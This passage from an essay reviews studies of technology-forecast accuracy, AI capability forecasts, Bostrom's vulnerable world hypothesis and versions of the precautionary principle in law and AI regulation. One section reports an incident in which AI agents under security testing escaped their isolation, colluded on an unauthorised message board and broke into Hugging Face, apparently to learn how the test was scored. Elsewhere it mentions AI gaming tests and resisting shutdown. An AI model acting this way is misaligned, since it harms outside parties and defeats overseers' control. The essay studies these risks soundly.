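Later studies used stricter scoring rules. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored the hundred technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed as "very likely" in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from published documents, 310 of them according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, did the same for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored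 descriptions of the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges on a five-point scale | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
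| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | Same rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Tested system, product on sale or trial use anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

Albright's judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). They gave the best ratings to business computers and satellite broadcasts into homes, and the worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright thought this was because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

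Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 per cent of their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes that as their level of confidence. They also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, and would have accepted odds of five to one in favour of some of them, or about 83 per cent, so he argues that they must have rated the main hundred higher than that. If he is right, they were badly overconfident. It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a poor score, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same innovations for comparison.

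Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. An event that came four years late counted the same as one that never came. Forecasters predicted dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late. Forecasts based on expert opinion were best at identifying which events would eventually happen, while forecasts from numerical trends were best at predicting when.

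The measured success rate of long-range forecasts depends a good deal on whose forecasts are counted. People often cite the 14 per cent for forecasts more than ten years ahead as proof that long-range forecasting fails. Mullins applied the same rule to a different set of documents and found a rate of 37 per cent for long-range technology forecasts, with those more than twenty years ahead doing no worse than ten-year ones. Expert opinion again did badly in Mullins's sample, with 10 hits out of 61, but nearly all of those forecasts came from a single report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Some of that report's forecasts were hard to score. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which arguably fits that description, dates from 1942.

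Kott and Perconti's rule was much easier to satisfy. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system by 2020, even if no army had adopted it or it had arrived years early. They threw out vague statements, and ten senior US Army scientists judged the rest. Forecasts about sensors, communications and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about vehicles, armour and weapons scored 0.65, which fits Albright's finding about computers. The study left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where a bad surprise would do the most harm.

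A larger gap in all of these studies is that they score only what people predicted, so they leave out technologies and effects that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and call a failure to foresee a technology as serious as a false alarm. An expert in 1930 who listed ten uses for Freon could have been right about all ten and still missed the damage to the ozone layer. Hit rates therefore help us judge how far to trust a forecast, but they are almost no help in estimating how often an advance has a result that nobody predicted.

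Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, including all those in the table. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or merely a wide choice of ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time may have been overconfident or perfectly calibrated. Few expected anyone to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also doubts the comparison with random guessing that Fye and colleagues and Mullins both used to show that forecasters beat chance.

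Muehlhauser rates most highly the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to answer precise questions about politics and economics with probabilities, then scored the answers. Accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years out, though Muehlhauser points out that it fell less than people usually claim. He adds that Tetlock's published scores covered only a few forecasts ten years ahead.

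### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence avoid some of these faults. Forecasters now give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the outcomes are often known within a year or two.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since been resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI test results, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters less than 10 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters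 had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. So far, the tournament has found that good short-term forecasters do not hold distinctive views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so accuracy on questions about hydrogen or mathematics gives little help in deciding whose estimates of that risk to trust.

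The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys of a panel of AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, the level forecast for the end of 2030. However, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the post, the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, and three different problems between them.

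A spring 2026 survey asked experts and superforecasters to forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At 80 per cent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts could still prove too high or too low, but most of the growth the panel expected in eight months had come in under three weeks. The measure is also nearing its upper limit, as METR's *Task-Completion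 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

AI models reached the top of a mathematics test faster. Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had corrected errors in its problems in between, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), and the corrected tier has 43. A rapid rise in scores is a forecasting error only if somebody predicted a slower one, as the tournament's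 forecasters did for the Olympiad.

Expert forecasts for more distant milestones vary a great deal. AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 they gave this an even chance of happening by about 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that in 2023 the date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and the answer was 2116. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but answers that differ by 69 years depending on the wording can hardly reflect a settled expert view.

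AI forecasts have also been too early. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has a question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old Atari game. In the spring of 2023, the median forecast was around 2026. By 26 July 2026, the date on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was 23 August 2028, so the expected arrival had come only about a year closer in three years. The date may have slipped because nobody has had much reason to put one system through that exact set of tests, and not because of what AI can do.

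Outside AI, over-optimism is the common error. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors. AI systems may soon do much of the forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several models are now statistically on par with superforecasters on its test. This should make forecasts cheaper, but it is unclear whether it will help predict results that nobody thinks to ask about.

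### The break-in at Hugging Face

These errors concern how capable AI systems would become. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was instead surprised by how its systems behaved. It was testing the computer-security skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

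METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

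The incident was only partly a surprise. OpenAI was running the test because it already regarded hacking skill as a danger, and AI researchers had long warned that a system trained to score well may look for ways round the test. So people had foreseen the general type of behaviour, but apparently not its scale, since the test relied on isolated agents and made no allowance for hundreds of them working together. A forecaster asked in June whether AI agents would some day attack an outside company might well have said yes, but could not have named a date or target.

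It is also a single incident, and it came to light partly because the victim noticed. A count of such incidents would miss any that nobody detected.

### The urn of inventions

The case for caution depends on rare but disastrous surprises. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than to careful policy. They cannot put a ball back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

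His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so the term covers disasters well short of extinction.

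Bostrom's best-known example is the atomic bomb. Before 1939 nobody could have known whether a bomb would need rare materials and a huge industrial effort, as it did, or whether anyone could make one with ordinary equipment. If it had been easy, cities might not have survived. He also imagines weapons that give an advantage to whichever country strikes first, and technologies whose users each do a little damage that is ruinous when added up. In all these cases, the inventors might see the danger and still be unable to prevent it.

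Only his remaining type is strictly an unforeseen result. It is a technology with a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident when people first use it. His examples include the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the Castle Bravo test, which was more powerful than predicted. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks the evidence does not justify confidence that it is false.

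### What a hundred safe discoveries can show

Suppose that every major discovery carries the same small chance *p* of a disaster, and that each is independent of the rest. The chance that *n* discoveries in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 discoveries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. It passes one half after about 700 discoveries. A risk that looks negligible for any single project therefore becomes serious as discoveries accumulate.

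The calculation also works backwards. Suppose there have been 100 major discoveries and no disaster. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 shows that *p* would have to be about 3 per cent for such a clean record to happen only one time in twenty. So the record rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a chance much above 3 per cent per discovery, but it is consistent with any smaller value. This limit is weak, because if the true figure were just under 3 per cent, the chance of a disaster in the next 100 discoveries would be about 95 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe discoveries.

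Some people prefer a single best estimate to a limit. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. After 100 safe discoveries, it puts the chance that the next one is a disaster at 1 in 102, and the chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 at about one half. Hardly anyone should accept the starting point, because it means that the first discovery had an even chance of being a disaster. Someone who starts out thinking that disasters are very unlikely will get a much lower figure from the same record, because with so few trials the estimate depends mostly on the starting belief.

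The figure of 100 is also chosen for convenience, since there is no agreed list of major discoveries. Counting every new drug and material would give a total of many thousands and a much lower limit. But most of those could not have caused a disaster under any circumstances, so we learn little about the risk from engineered viruses by adding synthetic dyes to the count.

Survival is even weaker evidence if a disaster would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. If the chance of disaster per discovery is 0.1 per cent, a run of 100 safe discoveries has a probability of about 90 per cent. If the chance is 3 per cent, the probability is about 5 per cent, so a clean record seems to favour the lower risk by about nineteen to one. But if every disaster causes extinction, anyone who looks back will find a clean record whichever risk is real, and on one way of reasoning the record favours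 neither. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect an "anthropic shadow", in a paper of that name. Philosophers dispute it, and on a rival view a person should count being alive as evidence for the lower risk, which restores the ratio of nineteen to one.

The anthropic shadow, which hides extinctions because no one survives to record them, does not hide lesser disasters. If an invention had killed a fifth of the world's population, the survivors would know, so the absence of any such event in the record is real evidence that such disasters are unlikely. Near misses are also visible, and they are stronger evidence than their number suggests. For example, bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, there would have been a catastrophic ozone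 hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s.

### Objections to the urn

Unlike a person drawing balls blindly from an urn, researchers can often foresee some of the results of their work, as the ignition report and the quick reaction to fission showed. CFCs were much closer to a blind draw. The urn analogy can't show how much of the danger comes from blind draws, because that depends on the field.

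The balls also affect one another. Lovelock's detector, another ball from the urn, helped expose the danger of CFCs. Vaccines make some diseases less dangerous, including diseases that somebody might release on purpose. If later discoveries tend to repair the damage from earlier ones, the formula above overstates the long-run danger, and anybody who stops research gives up the protections along with the risks. A defender of the urn model can reply that the order matters, because a vaccine that arrives ten years after a virus can't save the people who have already died.

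No evidence could count decisively against the hypothesis, since each safe discovery is compatible with a disastrous one later. This problem is less serious than it sounds. The same is true of the claim that a volcano will one day erupt, and geologists still have good reasons to believe it because they know how volcanoes work. Bostrom's example of an easily made atomic bomb has some support of this kind, since we can describe the physics that would have made it possible. A hidden accidental danger has much less, because almost by definition we don't know how it would work.

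The weakest part of the arithmetic is probably the assumption that every discovery carries the same chance of disaster. The chance that a new result about prime numbers will devastate civilisation is close to zero, while for a new method of altering viruses it may be well above 1 in 1,000. An average over all of science would be of little use to a regulator assessing either. If the danger is concentrated in a handful of fields, slowing all research would delay a great deal of useful work and remove only a little more risk than slowing those few.

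## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is meant for regulators who oversee one of those few dangerous fields and must decide what to do when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. It has no single agreed wording, and the wordings in use differ enough that the same project can pass under one and fail under another.

### From German clean-air law to Brussels

West German lawmakers brought the idea into environmental law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means taking care in advance. German law had long let the authorities avert dangers, but only when harm was sufficiently probable. The federal clean-air law of 1974 kept that rule and also required operators of large plants to take precautions against harmful effects, above all by cutting emissions as far as current technology allowed. Officials could then order a filter without proving that one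 factory's smoke was killing a particular forest.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, defended precaution in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), later translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought that nobody could reliably predict the distant effects of modern technology, and that ethics needed a rule for this situation. His rule, the "heuristic of fear", was to give "the prophecy of doom" more weight than "the prophecy of bliss". He did not specify how much more, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. He also held, almost without qualification, that people must not risk the extermination of humanity, however unlikely it is. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, objects that nobody could obey such a ban, because every option carries some slight risk of extermination.

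The strictest official wording of the precautionary principle is an early one, from the *World Charter for Nature* (1982). The UN General Assembly adopted the charter on 28 October of that year by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions and the United States voting against. Paragraph 11 requires anyone who proposes an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where people do not fully understand the potential harm, "the activities should not proceed", a standard that few new technologies could meet.

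Later agreements required less. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the principle to control pollutants, and the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol promised precautionary measures in its preamble. In June 1992 delegates in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective protective measures. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, so it can qualify without passing a full cost-benefit analysis, which would also test whether the goal is worth the cost.

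In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists from North America and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, an American non-profit organisation, convened them to define the principle. They wrote that when an activity raises threats of harm, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. They added that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof".

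The Rio wording removes an excuse for delay, whereas the Wingspread wording requires action and makes the developer prove safety. Turner and Hartzell point out that a person who takes no precautions still complies with the Rio wording if they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. They also note that only the added Wingspread sentence shifts the burden of proof, and that the main sentence is often quoted without it. Myers (2002), in *Questions for Precautionary Thinking*, a newsletter of the network that convened the Wingspread meeting, describes the common use of the principle as "a kind of emergency measure", for example to slow the development of a new technology.

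In February 2000 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, published a communication telling officials how to apply the principle. They should start from a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Any measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with measures in similar cases, and open to review as evidence comes in. The Commission wanted officials to examine costs and benefits, but held that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It let officials settle the burden of proof case by case, except for products such as medicines and pesticides, which already needed approval before sale.

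### Manson's three conditions

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the principle share a three-part structure. A damage condition describes the harm that matters. A knowledge condition sets out how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm. When both conditions hold, the principle calls for a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls a very similar scheme the "tripod".

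| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Moderate (David Resnik) | Serious harm, especially if irreversible | Scientific arguments make the threat plausible | Take reasonable measures, in proportion to the threat |
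| Strong (Wingspread) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Take precautions, and make the proponent prove safety |

The moderate version comes from the philosopher David Resnik, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In his view, a very improbable threat can still be plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously.

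Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen, so farmers need much less fertiliser. In greenhouse tests, the bacterium passed a gene to wild soil bacteria in 2 trays out of 40. Nobody knows whether this would happen in open fields. A few ecologists suspect the gene could spread into natural grassland and crowd out wild plants, and that nobody could then remove it.

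Under the Rio wording, the minister who licenses the bacterium cannot use unsettled science as a reason to reject a cheap safeguard, such as a strip of bare ground around each field. But she can still license the bacterium without the strip if she thinks the strip would not work or would cost too much, and the company could start selling the bacterium this year.

Under Resnik's wording, she must act, because the tray results make the threat plausible and its irreversibility makes it serious. She might license a few hundred hectares for three years, with bare strips and regular soil tests. The economist Alan Randall would see an extra advantage in this, since he requires less evidence to justify a remedy that produces evidence.

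Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to prove that the bacterium is safe, to whatever standard the regulator sets. Tests on forty greenhouse trays show little about how it would behave in fields, so the company cannot sell it. The company may still be able to run an outdoor trial, if the regulator treats the trial as a separate, smaller activity. Even the trial looks doubtful under the 1982 Charter, though nobody could gain the understanding that the Charter demands without one. Refusing the bacterium also keeps farmers using fertiliser, which pollutes rivers. Critics therefore say that a strong version of the principle leads to paralysis, because it forbids both approving the bacterium and refusing it.

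If the two trays had shown nothing and the ecologists had only a hunch, Resnik's version would probably no longer apply. Whether the Wingspread version would apply depends on what counts as a threat, which Turner and Hartzell find hard to settle. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity raises a threat, but if regulators insist on solid preliminary evidence, the principle no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was devised for. Turner and Hartzell also criticise the phrase "precautionary measures", which could mean giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage or preparing to repair it. It is also unclear what to do when human health and the environment conflict, or who should pay.

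Manson's scheme also shows a problem for the argument from surprise. The damage condition describes a foreseeable harm, so somebody has to think of the harm before the principle applies. No version in the table would have stopped Midgley from selling Freon in 1930, because nobody suspected that it threatened the ozone layer. Even the Charter's demand for full understanding applies only to activities that already look likely to pose a significant risk. The principle therefore helps much less with ignorance than with uncertainty. Treating a chemical's persistence as a warning sign, as the European Environment Agency suggests, only partly solves this problem.

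### Choosing, weighing evidence and following a procedure

People also use the principle for different purposes. One is to choose between options, and one proposed rule for doing so is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of licensing the bacterium is ruined grassland, and the worst outcome of refusing it is more polluted rivers, a decision-maker following maximin would refuse only if ruined grassland is worse.

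As a standard of evidence, the principle concerns what officials should assume while they wait for better data. Scientists usually try to avoid false alarms, so they do not report a link between a chemical and a disease until chance is an unlikely explanation. A regulator who applied the same standard could leave people exposed for decades. Some philosophers therefore argue that regulators should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Toxicologists already do something similar when they set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. They use this figure until they know more, even though they do not believe that humans are a hundred times as sensitive as rats.

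The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts people's picture of the world and slows science. This objection is strong if scientists apply the rule to their own beliefs, but weaker against regulators, who can treat a chemical as dangerous without believing that it is.

As a procedure, the principle governs how people reach a decision, including who has to prove what and who takes part. The Rio wording fits this description best, because it rules out one argument and leaves the choice open. The Wingspread group wanted the process to be democratic, to include the people affected, and to examine every alternative, including doing nothing. Shifting the burden of proof also changes incentives. A maker may prefer not to investigate a product that counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, but has a reason to run tests if it must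 show that the product is safe. The required proof need not be absolute, although critics often assume it must be.

Steel defends a principle that serves all three functions, but a principle can serve some without the others. A regulator could make the bacterium company pay for the tests, use cautious assumptions where the tests are inconclusive, and still decide by weighing costs against benefits. An argument that maximin is irrational would not affect the testing requirement.

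### The principle in law

None of the best-known texts is binding. The Rio Declaration and the World Charter are statements by governments, and the Wingspread statement has no official standing. The principle becomes binding when a treaty includes it, as the 1992 treaties on climate change and biodiversity do, though treaties leave governments much room to interpret it.

The precautionary principle has the most force in the European Union, whose founding treaties name it as a basis of environmental policy. In the Artegodan case, the EU's General Court extended it to health and consumer safety, holding that authorities must take appropriate measures against potential risks. Other EU judgments allow a country to restrict a product while studies remain inconclusive. World trade law gives the principle less weight. The 1994 agreement on food safety lets countries restrict imports provisionally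 when the evidence is insufficient. But in a 1998 ruling on hormones in beef, appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that the principle did not override the ordinary reading of that agreement.

A rule can also bind countries as customary international law, if most of them follow it and regard it as an obligation. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet confirmed that precaution had this status. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards" precaution becoming customary law.

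### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI experts think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They disagree about the probability, but most accept that it is not zero.
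2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers more than the environment, since states have also applied it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology.
3. The experts' alarm is enough to establish a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", so scientific disagreement does not excuse inaction.
4. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit it. The seabed chamber, for example, treated precaution as part of the care that states must take, even where they have only "plausible indications of potential risks".
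5. Human rights law leads to the same duty. States must protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats", according to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights.
6. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate it, including by supervising private companies, which human rights law does not bind directly.

Relying on human rights law is clever because it brings in courts and committees that already hear complaints. It would otherwise be hard to find a tribunal with the power to decide whether a state had been cautious enough about AI.

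The second step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite the international lawyer Arie Trouwborst, who holds that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. They also cite the beef hormones judges, who said that outside that field the principle still awaited an "authoritative formulation". Agreements about chemicals and food do not show that states accept the same rule for software. The strongest reply is that the Rio principle was always meant to protect people as well as nature.

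A government could also dispute whether the threat is plausible in the legal sense. Survey answers show that experts are worried, but a court would want to know why. Druzin and colleagues describe a mechanism, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal and resists being switched off. However, the human rights cases they cite involved dangers such as a waste tip, a reservoir and industrial pollution, and officials knew how these could hurt people, whereas experts dispute the mechanism for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the article appeared, would give a complainant some evidence that AI agents can act outside their intended limits, but it falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction.

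They cite the Human Rights Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia to show that states may have duties about threats ten to fifteen years away. The case is weaker support than it looks, because the committee did not find a violation of the islanders' right to life. It reasoned partly that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect them. A government accused of neglecting AI could use the same reasoning, at least if the danger is that distant.

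Even if every step of the argument holds, the duty may not require much of states. Human rights bodies let states choose their own means, so a government that required testing and incident reports could claim to have complied. Druzin and colleagues argue that AI products should stay off the market until their makers fully understand the potential harms. That is close to the wording of the 1982 Charter, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. A duty to protect life could also favour AI development. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, urges governments to use AI to protect life and improve health.

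Enforcement would be hardest in the leading AI countries, where it matters most. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the underlying treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as customary law. That may be true, but it does not provide a court to enforce the right. Their argument is therefore more useful now to campaigners and courts in Europe than as a way to force those countries to act.

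### The EU AI Act's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by how dangerous lawmakers consider them. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as screening job applications, carry duties to manage risks, keep records and let a human stop the system. Chatbots and deepfakes need labels, and most other uses face no special duties. The tiers mostly follow ordinary risk management. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so it does not address uncertainty. The bans rest mainly on a judgement that certain practices are wrong, which does not depend on uncertainty about their harm.

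The high-risk tier does borrow the procedural side of precaution, because a provider has to show that a system meets the requirements before selling it. But many providers are allowed to assess their own systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU delayed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

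Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, criticises risk-based regulation for judging each application separately, which makes it hard to assess the general risk of the technology. He compares this with nuclear energy, where countries have agreed on basic principles for management and waste as well as on rules for particular uses such as weapons. He proposes treating AI whose workings nobody can fully trace like a natural phenomenon that people use without fully understanding. He would apply the precautionary principle to such AI and have ordinary citizens help decide which risks are acceptable.

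His criticism fits the tiers better than it fits the whole Act. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and singles out those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. This is the Act's most precautionary feature, because training computation is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and the duties apply before anyone has shown that the model is harmful. Druzin and colleagues say that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, but its preamble lists problems of human control among the risks that developers should consider. In Manson's terms, the damage condition is large-scale harm, the knowledge condition is very easy to meet, and the remedy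 is mild. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but does not need its approval to release the model.

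## Whether the precautionary principle can guide a choice

Some critics accept the precautionary principle as advice about evidence or procedure but deny that it can help anyone choose between options. Several of their objections are logical and don't depend on whether a particular technology is dangerous.

### The charge of paralysis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), made the best-known objection of this kind:

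1. The strong version of the principle requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.
2. Every option poses some such risk, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. The strong version therefore forbids every option.

Sunstein calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, and he accepts that a risk needs some minimal scientific plausibility before it counts. He objects that the strong version gives no advice. As he wrote in *Precautions & nature* (2008), the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

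His main evidence is cases in which every option carries risks. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which warms the climate. In 2001 the United States government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year the stricter limit would cost more than $200 million and might save as few as five lives or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some water companies and leave their customers to dig wells, which in some areas would contain even more arsenic.

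Many people still think the principle gives clear advice in such cases. Sunstein thinks this is because they look at only one of the risks. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so they notice the harm from a new drug more than the cure that never arrived. Most would also rather lose $20 for certain than face a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. This preference for insurance makes precaution attractive, but it doesn't help when the precaution has its own small chance of disaster.

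According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's argument relies on two unstated assumptions: that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle mention serious harm, so a minor side effect of a precaution doesn't count against taking it. The Wingspread wording has no such limit, however, so Sunstein was criticizing a real version of the principle.

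Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, which the person proposing the activity has the burden of overcoming. American drug companies already work under such a rule, because they need Food and Drug Administration approval before they can sell a new drug. A law could also require the proponent to prove that the benefits outweigh the costs, so officials could take trade-offs into account. For example, the owner of a planned nuclear plant might win approval by showing that it would replace coal. Sachs concedes that nobody should apply the strong version to every risk.

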